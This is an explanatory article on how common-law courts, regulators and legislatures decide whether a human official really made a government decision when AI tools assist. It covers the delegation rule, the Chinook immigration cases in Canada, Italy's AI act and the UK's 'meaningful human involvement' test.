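# Rules that a person must make government decisions, and how officials read them when AI is used

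## What it means for an official to make a decision, and where AI enters

Public officials decide every day whether to pay a person a benefit, grant them a visa, issue them a licence or open an investigation into them. A statute normally names the office-holder who has the power to decide, such as a minister or the head of an agency, and lawyers call that office-holder the decision-maker. Agencies increasingly use AI before the decision-maker acts, to sort applications, score them for risk, summarise files and draft letters. Governments commonly respond to concern about this by giving assurances that they have not delegated decision-making to the machine, and in some places the law requires a human decision.

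Both the assurance and the legal requirement depend on what counts as making a decision. That becomes hard to define once a tool has processed the papers before the official reads them. A tool here means any computer system, whether AI or a fixed set of rules, that does part of the work on a case. Judges faced a similar problem long before computers, because ministers have always relied on other people to read the file. Their answers still apply to government decisions in common-law countries such as England, Australia and New Zealand.

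### The rule against delegation

A person to whom a statute gives a power must use it personally, unless the law lets that person pass it on. Passing it to someone or something else is delegation, and the old Latin tag for the rule, *delegatus non potest delegare*, means roughly that a delegate may not delegate. Two reasons stand behind the rule, according to Sales (2025), in *AI and Public Law*, a lecture that the UK Supreme Court justice gave to government lawyers. If someone else decides, the person whom the legislature chose has not in fact decided. That person can also shuffle off an accountability that belongs to the office. (The US "nondelegation doctrine", which concerns how far Congress may hand its own law-making power to agencies, is a different matter.)

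A modern government could not function if it applied the rule literally. In 1943, in *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works*, a company challenged the British government's requisition of its factory for the war. The regulations gave the power to the Commissioners of Works, whose head was a minister, but a civil servant in the ministry had made the decision. The company argued that this was unlawful delegation, and it lost. Lord Greene held that ministers' functions were "so multifarious that no minister could ever personally attend to them", a passage Kerr (2020) quotes in *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)*.

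Under the Carltona principle, which came out of this case, a civil servant acting in the minister's name is legally acting as the minister. The principle is not quite an exception to the rule, because the minister transfers no power to the civil servant. The minister stays answerable to Parliament for the result.

*Adams* is the leading example of the principle's limits. In 1973 a junior minister signed an order detaining Gerry Adams, later the leader of Sinn Féin, without trial. The legislation applied "where it appears to the Secretary of State" that a person was involved in terrorism, and nobody could show that the Secretary of State had considered the case. The Supreme Court held the detention unlawful 47 years later and quashed Adams's convictions for trying to escape from it. Kerr considered the framework of the legislation, its wording and the gravity of the consequences. Workload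 was also a factor. A later Secretary of State had considered every such order personally, so the task was evidently possible. By contrast, the courts had earlier let junior ministers set minimum terms for life prisoners, which involved 274 cases in 1990 alone. It is debatable how far *Adams* narrows the principle. The legal scholar Paul Daly, in Administrative Law Matters' *Escape from Carltona?* (2020), thought the ruling was consistent with the older cases and unlikely to change much.

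Agencies defend using AI with much the same argument the government made in 1943, that there are too many files. But Lord Greene was talking about responsible officials, so the argument does not automatically extend to AI. Sales warns against assuming that Carltona covers automated systems, or that a statute that permits delegation to a person also permits "delegation" to a machine, because legislators very often did not have such systems in mind. Bateman (2019) goes further in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and Legality*, arguing that public law by default attributes the use of a statutory power to a human being who bears political and social responsibility for it. Bateman advises lawyers to be sceptical of automating such powers until a system meets the standards that follow from this.

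Butler (2025), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Delegation and the Modern Machinery of Government*, finds a weakness in the delegation rule itself. Judges developed it to keep discretion and political accountability with the right person, but over the decades it has come to allow a great deal of delegation inside government. Butler concludes that the rule faces serious difficulty accommodating algorithmic decisions. If that is right, an assurance that no delegation has taken place may mean less than it appears to, because officials can pass on so much work without it counting as delegation.

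### Dictation and fettering

A decision-maker can keep a power in form but fail to use it, for example by deciding at another's dictation. Taking advice is lawful, and Sales notes that courts do not treat it as delegation so long as the adviser has not dictated the result. The standard example of dictation is a 1970 case, *H Lavender & Son v Minister of Housing and Local Government*. A company wanted to dig sand and gravel on farmland, and the housing minister refused under a policy of refusing in such areas whenever the agriculture minister objected. Although the right minister had issued the refusal, the court quashed it because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision. Courts have also called this failing a "rubber stamp". With AI, rubber-stamping means approving a tool's output without considering the case.

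The related fault is fettering, in which a decision-maker who has discretion applies a fixed rule without looking at the individual case. Discretion is the legal freedom to choose between outcomes on the merits of a case. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025), a guide for Australian agencies, lists the usual signs that a statute grants discretion: the decision-maker "may" do something, must judge whether a person is "fit and proper", or must be satisfied that a condition is met.

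Officials with discretion may still adopt a rule, as Reid (1970) made clear in *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology*. A statute said that the government "may" make grants towards new industrial plant, and the ministry had adopted a rule of paying nothing on any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million in three years on gas cylinders costing about £20 each, so at the basic grant rate of 20% the rule denied it about £800,000. The House of Lords found nothing wrong with the rule. Lord Reid reasoned that a large authority that has handled many similar applications will almost certainly have developed a policy precise enough to call a rule, and that it may apply the policy if it remains willing to hear anyone with something new to say. He wrote, "What the authority must not do is to refuse to listen at all." The ministry's officers had carefully considered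 everything that the company put to them.

That standard allows more automation than it may appear to. A tool that measures every file against the same criteria resembles the £25 rule, and Sales lists consistency among the strengths of such systems. The requirement to listen is harder to meet. Someone will always have a relevant circumstance that the tool's designers didn't provide for, and the human decision-maker must not refuse to consider it. An official who sees only the tool's output may never learn of that circumstance.

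Unthinking reliance on a tool can fall under several of these headings at once. The legal scholar Marion Oswald, in a 2018 passage that Zerilli quotes in lecture slides, distinguished them partly by who built the tool. A public body that relies unthinkingly on its own algorithm could be fettering its discretion. If an outside firm built or runs the algorithm, a court might regard this as illegal delegation. Or the body might have settled the case in advance by surrendering its judgment.

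None of this establishes a settled rule that a human must personally exercise every discretion. The Commonwealth Ombudsman tells agencies that Australian courts have given no clear and definitive guidance on this, and advises them to avoid automating discretions until they have independent legal advice.

### Five ways a computer enters a decision

The faults above assume that one can tell advice from decision. Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts federal bills, has a list that helps with this. OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note*, in its version of March 2026, covers five uses of a computer in an administrative decision:

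1. Deciding. The system itself grants or refuses. The simplest systems calculate a rate of payment from a formula in the legislation.
2. Recommending. The system proposes a result to the decision-maker.
3. Guiding. The system supports the decision-maker along the way, for example with commentary on the relevant law or policy.
4. Summarising. The system produces a summary or a preliminary assessment of the case. The UK Home Office's former "visa streaming" tool, which graded visa applications by risk, belongs roughly here.
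5. Finding facts. The system establishes something about the person, for example by matching data from different sources.

Deciding is the only task for which OPC states that the agency needs express legislative authority. The agency gets this authority through an authorising provision, a statutory clause that lets a computer make a decision and treats the result as a named official's. The requirement rests on a narrow legal meaning of "decision". The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) explains that, for judicial review, Australian courts reserve the word for something "final or operative and determinative". A conclusion that someone reaches on the way to the final result generally does not count.

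The list is not ordered by influence. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which recovered supposed overpayments from welfare recipients, made an error of fact when it assumed that a person's income was spread evenly across reporting periods. The government later refunded A$740 million to more than 381,000 people, according to Sales's 2025 lecture in Singapore, *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance*. The Attorney-General's Department accepts that some automated steps affect the final decision so much that they may deserve the same safeguards as a fully automated decision.

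The boundaries between categories are not fixed either. A Senate committee's list in the Australian Parliament's *Automated decision-making* also has five entries, but one is making "an interim assessment or decision leading up to the final decision". OPC's closest entry is a preliminary assessment "for use by a decision maker". The same software could be classed as making interim decisions on the committee's list and as writing summaries on OPC's.

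### Where the requirement comes from

People who say that a human must decide may mean any of three bodies of rules. Sales treats them separately, and they differ in whom they protect and who enforces them.

General administrative law supplies the rules on delegation, dictation and fettering. They apply to all statutory powers, whatever tool the official uses, and a person who thinks an official has broken them can ask a court for judicial review. The court checks whether the procedure was fair, whether the decision-maker stayed within the power and whether the result was one a reasonable decision-maker could reach, but it does not normally retake the decision. Judges made most of these rules with human officials in mind. Legal Futures' *Automated decision-making among new Law Commission projects* reported that the Law Commission for England and Wales, when it took on a reform project in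 2025, observed that no specific legal framework governs automated decisions by public bodies. The New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026) announced a review in April and noted that New Zealand has no overarching law, standards or guidance on the subject.

Data protection law governs how both companies and governments use information about identifiable people. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". The UK kept that wording after leaving the EU, then rewrote the provision through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025), which defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". Australia's privacy law instead requires organisations, from 10 December 2026,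 to describe certain uses of computer programs in their privacy policies. The privacy regulator, the OAIC, consulted on this duty in *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026), and the law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth explains it to clients in *Automated decision-making*.

Government AI policy consists of principles, guidelines and instructions that governments address largely to their own agencies. Sales calls the British version "soft law" because it aims to influence conduct but is not legally binding. Critics object that nothing ensures public authorities will follow it. In the United States, the White House budget office instructed federal agencies in 2025 to take extra precautions when an AI tool's output is a "principal basis" for certain decisions.

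These bodies of rules cover different cases. British Oxygen could challenge the £25 rule in court because administrative law protects companies as well as people. If a machine had applied the rule, data protection law would not have protected the company, because that law covers only personal data. The rules also use different words to define when their requirements apply.

| Trigger words | Where they appear | What they set off |
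|---|---|---|
| "solely" | EU GDPR, article 22; also in the UK's version, before and after 2025 | In the EU, a right not to be subject to the decision, with exceptions; in the UK since the reform, mainly a set of safeguards |
| "meaningful" (human involvement) | UK GDPR, article 22A, from the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* | Where it is absent, the decision counts as based "solely" on automated processing |
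| "principal basis" | White House budget office's instructions to US federal agencies | Extra precautions by the agency |
| "substantially and directly related" (to making a decision) | Australian Privacy Principle 1.7, from 10 December 2026 | Disclosure in the organisation's privacy policy |

### The sample claim

An invented case, the sample claim, shows how much depends on the choice of words. A person applies for disability support. Under the statute, the head of the agency "may" pay support to someone whose disability seriously limits daily life, and the head has lawfully authorised an official to use that power. Before the official opens the file, a tool summarises it, scores it, suggests refusal and drafts the refusal letter. The official has 60 files to finish in a 480-minute working day, or eight minutes for each. Within that time the official clicks "accept", and the letter goes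 out in the official's name.

In OPC's terms, the tool has summarised and recommended, and formally it has decided nothing. The Attorney-General's Department describes a very similar pattern, in which a computer recommends a decision and a human signs it without significant analysis of the data. It lists this among the processes that contribute to a decision without alone determining it. A judge with *Lavender* in mind might disagree, because in that case the right minister signed the decision without making it himself.

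On one reading, the official refused the claim, because the official held the power, chose to click and answers for the result. The tool only did preparatory work of the kind that junior staff have always done. Others hold that the official made the decision only if they considered this person's case in a way that could have changed the outcome. Eight minutes may or may not have been enough for that. If the official merely approved what was on the screen, then on this view nobody with the power to refuse the claim has properly done so.

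On a third reading, the tool made the decision if its score and suggestion largely settled the outcome, however conscientious the official was. The remaining reading leaves the matter to the legislature, which may openly authorise machines to make decisions. On that view, an agency that wants a machine to refuse claims should be able to point to a provision that allows it, and should not treat an official's click as the human decision the statute requires.

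## The view that the official who signs has decided

Most departments that use AI on casework take the first of these readings, which can be called the signature reading, although officials now usually sign by clicking. Under this reading, if a statute gives a power to an official and that official issues the result, the official has decided and the department has delegated nothing, however much of the file a tool prepared.

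Canada's immigration department (IRCC) applies this view to refusals, which are the decisions that applicants take to court. *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a briefing note that IRCC officials wrote to help their minister answer questions in Parliament, suggests the reply "Our tools do not refuse applications". It adds that trained officers make all refusals and "remain accountable for outcomes". IRCC's models do automatically approve the eligibility stage of some straightforward applications, and the note cites a section of the immigration statute that lets automated systems make decisions.

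There is a good case for this reading. A senior official who refuses a licence after reading a junior's two-page note has taken advice but has not delegated the decision. The same seems true if software wrote an identical note.

This reading also keeps responsibility with someone the applicant can identify, because the official who signs cannot use the excuse that the computer made the decision.

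A test based on influence also has problems. The order of questions on a form, the policy manual, the template letter and a colleague's remark all influence a decision. If influence alone were enough, every spreadsheet would be a decision-maker. The spreadsheet example is realistic, because the software at the centre of the Canadian litigation runs in Microsoft Excel. A judge can usually tell from the record who issued a decision, but to measure influence, the judge would have to reconstruct an official's thinking, perhaps years later.

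Still, a signature does not always show who decided, because an official may sign at someone else's dictation, as the minister did in *Lavender*. A careful defender of this view therefore treats the signature as strong but rebuttable evidence that the official decided. Canadian judges have reached roughly the same position.

### A British minister's answer on asylum summaries

In April 2026 a member of the UK Parliament asked what the Home Office was doing to keep incomplete or inaccurate AI summaries from reaching asylum caseworkers. The department had just started using a tool that summarizes the transcripts of asylum interviews. The minister Alex Norris replied on 28 April, in the Home Office's *Asylum* (2026), that the department had designed the tool on the "Human in the Loop" principle, so that it was "not possible for decision makers to use the tool to decide" a claim. Decision-makers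 must read all the evidence and case notes before they decide, and quality checkers ask whether they considered every document.

This view is hard to fault as a statement about legal power. The tool produces a summary but cannot grant or refuse asylum, and the official holds that power throughout.

Norris's answer contains almost nothing about how the summaries influence officials. An official could read the summary, form a view and then skim the transcript for support, and nothing Norris described in the tool's design would prevent this. The safeguard is the instruction to read everything, which is not evidence that officials do so. The quality checks could supply some evidence, but Norris gave no results from them. The question was about accuracy, and on that Norris described expert testing and a feedback inbox for a different tool, which searches policy documents. A similar approach for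 the summaries was still "being set out", although caseworkers could already use them.

The words "not possible" are true only in the sense that officials cannot have the tool issue a decision. They can still reach a decision by relying on it, since otherwise the department would not need its instruction.

### The Chinook cases

Canada's Federal Court, which reviews immigration refusals, has repeatedly dealt with the view that the official who signs has decided, because of a program called Chinook. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) developed it in 2018 to cope with growing numbers of applications to visit, study or work in Canada. Chinook takes information from the department's main case database and displays details such as age and marital status in columns. It also offers ready-made reasons for refusal, which the officer can adapt. Officers can open the original documents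 alongside it, but applicants suspect that some look only at the columns.

IRCC first sought a ruling on Chinook on its own initiative, in the Federal Court case *Ocran c. Ministre de la Citoyenneté et de l’Immigration* (2022). The applicant, a Ghanaian woman challenging the refusal of a study permit, had not complained about the software. The government raised it, offered an affidavit about it and asked the court to decide whether case records were incomplete because IRCC did not keep the Chinook spreadsheets. Justice Little upheld the refusal on other grounds and declined to rule on the software because the parties had no dispute about the record. The legal scholar Gideon Christian (2022), in *Canada Study Permit Litigation*, described the case as IRCC's unsuccessful attempt to win judicial approval for Chinook.

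The Federal Court came close to approving this view a year later, in *Haghshenas v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2023). Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian who wanted to start a lift and escalator business in Canada, argued that the refusal of his work permit was based on AI in the form of Chinook. Justice Brown answered that "the Decision was made by a Visa Officer and not by software". He agreed that AI had assembled some of the input but thought this irrelevant, because a court reviews whether the decision is reasonable on the record. Asking instead how the officer had produced it would, he said, "elevate process over substance".

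The immigration lawyer Sergio Karas (2026), in *AI and accountability*, still called *Haghshenas* the leading authority in July 2026. The decision's factual basis is thin. Another lawyer, Pushkar Prehar, writes in *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools* that nobody had briefed the court on how Chinook works, and that the government had not rebutted Haghshenas's claims about it in its pleadings. The judge therefore took Chinook to be AI, which IRCC denies. The court did have the officer's notes, which began by stating that the officer had reviewed the application and then raised particular doubts about it. For example, the business plan offered no evidence of potential clients and budgeted for an office but not a warehouse.

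Later applicants tried to show from the circumstances that no officer could have considered the file. Mondaq's *How to Challenge a Legal Decision Made With AI* describes two such attempts. In *Espinosa Cotacachi* (2024), the officer refused a whole family quickly and in similar words, and the applicant inferred that the officer had delegated the decision to AI. The court found the similarity natural because the family had relied on the same documents. In *Pjetracaj* (2025), the court wanted "clear evidence" that using Chinook had made a decision unfair or unreasonable, and saw no evidence that the officer had used it.

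One issue in the Federal Court's *Juarez Lopez v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2025) was that the officer's reasons for refusing a study permit had the same time stamp as the entry recording the use of Chinook. Justice Grammond held that this did not show how long the officer had spent on the application and was not enough to suggest that the officer "did not really make the decision". The court's approach has not changed in 2026. In January the lawyer Afshin Yazdani (2026) reported in *The Federal Court's dismissal of repetitive challenges to C-11 work permit refusals* that the court had rejected a claim of "mass refusal" in the same permit category that Haghshenas had used.

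The fullest evidence came in the Federal Court's *Mehrara v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2024). Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian who had run a production business, wanted to study management in Canada. She and her son filed a 1,105-page affidavit from an immigration lawyer who researches Chinook. The court also had an affidavit explaining the software and another from the officer, who was cross-examined. The applicants calculated how little time the officer could have had for their file and asked the court to stop presuming, in any case involving Chinook, that the officer had considered all the evidence.

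Justice Battista declined because the calculation rested on untested assumptions and the presumption is longstanding. Without it, officers would have to itemise and analyse every piece of evidence. The judge also found that Chinook, at least in its current form, organises information and does not recharacterise it or add anything from outside the application. The judge still set aside the officer's refusal of Mehrara's application, because the officer had doubted that her study plan was a logical step without dealing with her detailed explanation of it.

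These rulings support the signature reading less than their number suggests. In most of them the court presumed, rather than found, that the officer had read the file, and held that the applicant had failed to prove otherwise. This is hard to prove because each day IRCC deletes the material that Chinook generates. Justice Battista warned that this deletion "may not reflect best practice", particularly where the software has shown the officer a risk warning. In *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in Administrative Law Matters, Paul Daly concluded that applicants are entitled to know "not much at all" about the technology behind a decision, and that campaigners should look to information requests and law reform instead.

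An applicant can succeed by challenging the officer's reasons. Karas and Asadi (2026), in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, advise that an applicant must connect the tool to a concrete error. They cite two 2023 cases, *Safarian* and *Khosravi*, in which Justice Grammond found stock phrases in the refusals. Stock phrases are not unlawful in themselves, but the court must be satisfied that the officer thought about the facts, and in these cases it was not. In *Khosravi*, the judge added that a decision may well be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer a "truncated vision" of the application.

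This approach treats specific reasons as a sign that a person has looked at the case. That was reasonable when the software could offer only stock phrases, but generative AI can write reasons as specific as those in *Haghshenas*, and they may be false. In April 2026 The Gleaner (2026), citing the Toronto Star, reported on a refusal letter to a Dr Adé, a biomedical researcher at McMaster University. The letter said her job duties did not match the Canadian work experience she claimed, and listed duties such as wiring control circuits and building robot panels. She had never done any of this or mentioned it in her application. According to the Star's account, quoted in Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, the letter's disclaimer said that an officer had verified all the AI-generated content and that IRCC had not used generative AI "to make or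 recommend a decision".

On the signature reading, the disclaimer could be accurate about who decided. The officer would have refused the application and made a bad mistake in doing so. But the letter also shows that the assurance is of little use to an applicant, since the reasons given with it contained mistakes that an officer with the file open should have caught at once.

### Italy's article 14

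Italy has put a version of the assurance into law. Article 14 of its AI act, *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132* (2025), covers public administration. Its central paragraph provides that AI may serve as a tool and support for making administrative decisions, with respect for the autonomy and decision-making power of the person, who remains solely responsible for the decisions and procedures in which an authority has used AI.

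The article's final words fit the signature reading best, because they make a person responsible regardless of how closely that person looked at the case. The bar association of Sondrio (Ordine degli Avvocati di Sondrio) summarised the article for lawyers in much this way in *In G.U. la nuova legge italiana sull’intelligenza artificiale*, saying that AI is always a support and that responsibility rests with officials.

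The rest of the sentence allows more demanding readings. An authority hardly respects an official's autonomy and decision-making power if it gives the official only enough time to approve what is on the screen, so a court could require real consideration of the case. A court could also hold that a tool does more than support the official if its score settles nearly every outcome, though Article 14 contains no test for this. At least for AI systems, the text is hardest to reconcile with the fourth reading, on which a legislature may openly hand decisions to machines.

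The article differs from Canadian practice on evidence. It requires authorities to let the people affected know how the AI works and to make its use traceable. An Italian authority that deleted its tool's output every day would have trouble meeting that duty, and an applicant in Italy may find it easier than one in Canada to prove what the official saw.

### Who answers for the tool

Critics object most strongly to the comparison with a junior's note. A senior official who doubts the note can call in the junior, ask what is missing and why, and discipline a junior who made something up, but can do none of this with an AI tool. Defenders reply that the official is responsible for the work of both. The law has never let a decision-maker escape responsibility by blaming a poor adviser, so on this view it does not matter whether the adviser could be punished too.

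The reply seems right about blame. Norris's answer is a small example, since a member of Parliament asked about the software and a minister had to respond. But answering for something also means being able to explain it, and here a tool differs from a junior. The officer in *Mehrara* said under cross-examination that she did not know what Chinook's risk indicators were. This made no difference because her file contained none, but if it had contained one, she would have been responsible for a warning she could not explain. An official can compensate by checking the original documents, which is why the Home Office's case relies so heavily on its instruction to read everything. The reply therefore holds only if officials do that reading, which a signature does not prove.

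A second objection concerns the people who choose the tool. Bellissimo Law Group (2026), the firm that represented the applicant in *Juarez Lopez*, argues that risk indicators, summaries and refusal templates influence how an officer reaches a decision, even when a human signs it. Michael Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues more broadly that a final human review leaves delegated authority "embedded upstream", in the choices of those who designed and approved the system. Santoro is mainly concerned with software that sets its own intermediate goals and acts continuously, such as a platform running a city's traffic and energy. Santoro accepts that a human reviewer did preserve accountability when older systems flagged risks or summarised files.

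Defenders can accept much of this. The people who choose the design are usually officials too, and they can be held to account for it. But then the signature identifies only one of the people responsible, often the one with the least control. A visa officer, for example, does not choose which columns Chinook displays or how many applications arrive in a day.

### The sample claim on this reading

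Under the signature reading, the official decided the sample claim, refusing it on the tool's advice. The eight minutes may show that the official decided badly, but not that anyone else made the decision.

The claimant could still win. If the letter ignored a specialist's report in the file, a court that followed *Mehrara* could set the refusal aside because the reasons did not deal with the evidence. Pointing to the click would do little to help the claimant. The workload of 60 files a day is better evidence than a shared time stamp, but it is only an average, and the official may have spent half an hour on this file and two minutes on others.

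The sample claim also goes further than the Canadian cases, because its tool suggested refusal. IRCC stresses that its tools can neither refuse an application nor recommend that an officer refuse it. If an officer's signature is enough to make the decision the officer's, the second safeguard is unnecessary, because a recommendation is only advice. By including that safeguard in its assurances, the department in effect concedes that a tool's influence on the officer matters too.

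Suppose the agency now changes the system so that the refusal letter goes out automatically unless the official objects within eight minutes. Under the signature reading, no official has made this decision, because no official has issued anything. Yet if the official would have clicked "accept" without looking, the claimant is treated the same in both versions.

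## The view that the official must really consider the case

Data protection regulators would treat the two versions of that system alike. On their reading, a human decision requires an official who could have changed the outcome and who actually considered whether to. Clicking "accept" instead of letting the eight minutes run out therefore adds nothing if the official never looked at the file, and hardly matters if the official studied the evidence and agreed with the refusal.

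Data protection law protects people affected by decisions that a machine made alone. Strictly speaking, this is not a test of who made the decision. But whether a machine made it alone depends on what the official did, so the test competes with the reading that an official's signature is enough.

### The UK test

The UK put the test into statute with the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which replaced article 22 of the UK GDPR with articles 22A to 22D. The new articles have applied in full since 5 February 2026 and cover decisions that are both significant and solely automated. A decision is significant if it has a legal effect on a person, or an effect of similar weight, so refusing someone a benefit or a visa qualifies.

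A decision is solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". The Act does not define that phrase, but it requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision came from profiling, which means using software to evaluate a person from their data, for example to predict how reliable they are. The UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026; ADM means automated decision-making) that this matters because profiling is often so complex that reviewers struggle to explain or challenge the result. An official can check a claimant's age against a birth certificate, but no document in the file will confirm a score that predicts whether the claimant is exaggerating.

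The same section of the Act sets a looser test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An official with an "accept" button has that opportunity even if they never think about using it. Parliament chose different words for everyone else, which suggests that "meaningful" involvement takes more than a chance to intervene. However, Article 22D lets ministers declare by regulations, with Parliament's approval, that certain kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. A government could use this power to settle a dispute about its own tools.

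When a significant decision is solely automated, article 22C requires the organisation to give the person information about the decision and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) interprets the information requirement generously. A general privacy notice is not enough, because the person needs to know which factors counted in their own case and whether profiling played a part. The organisation must normally respond to a challenge within a month. The applicants in the Chinook cases would have gained a lot from such a rule.

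Article 22B is stricter about sensitive information, including health data. An organisation may not take a solely automated decision that uses such data unless the person has explicitly consented or another narrow condition applies. For a public body, that condition will usually be that the law requires or authorises the decision and a substantial public interest justifies using the data.

Before the reform, the strict approach applied generally, and organisations could take solely automated decisions with significant effects only if a contract made them necessary, the law authorised them or the person had explicitly consented. The ICO describes the change as one "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* (2026). Public Law Project, a legal charity, criticised the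 change in evidence to Parliament, saying that, except where sensitive data is used, the bill removed people's existing right not to have computers make significant decisions about them without meaningful human involvement.

The reform changed the definition of a solely automated decision much less. The regulator's earlier guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, called for someone to weigh up and interpret the result before applying it. It also described a solely automated process as one that "excludes any human influence on the outcome", which, taken literally, would have excused an agency whose officials did almost nothing. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* presents the new wording as a clarification of what the regulator had already said.

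One limit comes from the ICO's view that deciding involves evaluating or analysing personal information. On that view, a system that only applies a simple rule set by a human, such as a shop's payment terminal that rejects a type of card the shop does not take, is not making a decision of its own. This leaves room to argue about whether a scheme like Robodebt, which applied a fixed rule to data about each person, made decisions.

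### What an official has to be able to do

The criteria go back to guidelines that European regulators issued in 2018 on the EU's own article 22. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, quotes their central warning that an organisation "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". Under the guidelines, the person involved should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

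The ICO's current guidance, a draft on which it consulted until May 2026, expands this into five criteria. The official should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

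The ICO expects someone to really consider the case in every decision about a person. Spot checks do not meet this expectation because the unchecked cases have no human involvement. Designing the system does not count either, because the designers finish their work long before any particular person's case arrives. This rules out one defence of the signature reading, that the officials who chose the tool supply the human judgment.

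Formal authority to depart from a system's output is not enough. In 2019 the ICO told organisations that reviewers must feel confident they will not be penalised for doing so, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). The Dutch document points out that software can also reduce an official's authority. An official who used to work out a tailored solution may now be able to choose only yes or no on the screen. The document argues that the more the official has to adapt to the algorithm, the more automated the decision becomes.

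A competent official must understand both the subject and the tool. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests that organisations ask whether their staff could make the decision without the algorithm. It also expects staff to understand in general how the algorithm reaches its results, since otherwise they would have to redo the whole assessment to judge the output. Some respondents to the consultation thought such understanding impossible for certain systems. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making* reports their view that intervention cannot be meaningful when an algorithm relies on incomprehensible data and processes. That seems too strong, because an official who cannot follow a score can still set it aside and decide from the documents, although the tool then saves the agency little time.

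The Dutch document goes further than the ICO's list on information. It says officials should be free to consider facts that the algorithm did not use. In one of its examples, an algorithm might wrongly treat a blank address field as suspicious when the field is blank because the person's address is protected. If officials cannot consider such facts, the decision may still count as solely automated. Lord Reid's requirement to listen implies much the same freedom. The order in which information appears also matters, because an official who first sees the label "potential fraudster" will interpret the rest of the file with that label in mind.

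The ICO's five criteria do not mention workload, a serious omission for an official with 60 files a day. The Dutch regulator treats it as a separate component. Its document cites research on content moderators at a large social network. They typically had a few seconds for each post, and the researcher hesitated to call them decision-makers. In its final guidance of July 2025, the regulator calls for manageable workloads, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025).

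Finally, the official must be involved before the decision takes effect, while they can still change it. The ICO uses the term "human intervention" only for a review that a person requests afterwards, so an agency cannot defend a refusal that nobody read by pointing out that the claimant may ask for a review. The Dutch regulator says that if officials come in only at the end and merely check an algorithm's output, the decision has essentially already been made, though a thorough analysis at that stage can still be meaningful.

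### Whether anyone can tell what the official was thinking

Nearly all these criteria describe an official's circumstances. A well-trained official with full authority, the whole file and plenty of time may still click "accept" without thinking, while another may understand the decisive document in two minutes. A critic can fairly say that the regulators ended up testing whether officials were able to consider a case, although they had set out to test whether officials did so.

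The ICO's list does require the official to review the decision and take the relevant data into account, but it is hard to prove whether the official did so. The Canadian courts left that problem to applicants, whereas regulators put the burden on the organisation. The ICO tells organisations to record how the human took part in each decision.

This view has affected the Dutch tax administration. In an August 2025 letter, its regulator asked for a plan to ensure, among other things, that selecting someone as a risk has significant consequences for them only after meaningful human intervention (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025). The tax administration's response (Belastingdienst) lists the regulator's concerns, including that such intervention did not always take place, or that the administration had not yet been able to demonstrate it. Under the signature reading, this lack of proof would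 have counted in the administration's favour.

A record may not show that the official really considered the case. A ticked box that says "I have considered all the evidence" proves no more than the official's signature does. The disclaimer in the letter to Dr Adé shows how weak such a statement can be as evidence.

Patterns across many cases are harder to fake. In 2019 the ICO wanted organisations' monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with a system and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its output, because their decisions might in effect be solely automated. But agreement alone proves little, because if a tool is wrong in 2% of cases, an official who catches every error will still agree with it 98% of the time. Over a day of 60 files, that official would disagree with the tool about once, while one who never looks would not disagree at all.

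The Dutch document suggests better methods. Officials can decide some cases before they see the algorithm's result, and the agency can then compare their decisions with it. The agency can also mix in people whom the algorithm did not select, so that officials cannot assume that everyone they review is a risk. Methods like these can show whether officials in general add anything, but not what one official thought about one claimant. Still, courts and regulators routinely infer states of mind from circumstances, and a claimant who can show that nobody in the office ever disagrees with the tool has better evidence than a time stamp.

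So the objection limits what the test can prove about a single case, but it doesn't make the test meaningless. A more practical worry is that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently, and the regulator's own *ADM impact assessment* (ICO, 2026) refers to evidence that they do.

### What happens when the official did consider the case

The safeguards in article 22C do not apply if an official is meaningfully involved, however much the tool influenced the result. Suppose an agency refuses two people because of the same faulty score. The first claimant's official never opened the file, so the claimant can demand an explanation, a human review and a chance to contest the outcome. The second claimant's official read everything but trusted the score on the one point that mattered, so that claimant has none of these rights under article 22C.

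There is a logic to this. The safeguards make up for the absence of a human, and the second claimant had one. But the exchange is fair only if the official's attention protects the claimant about as well as the safeguards would have, and the official may not have known that the score could be wrong. Other rules may still help. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide for London councils, notes that many automated processes outside the old article 22 still carried duties of human review and transparency under wider data protection law or public-sector rules. An agency could also simply offer the four safeguards to everyone. (The EU's highest court has approached the problem differently, by holding in its SCHUFA judgment that a score can itself be the decision if someone else draws strongly on it.)

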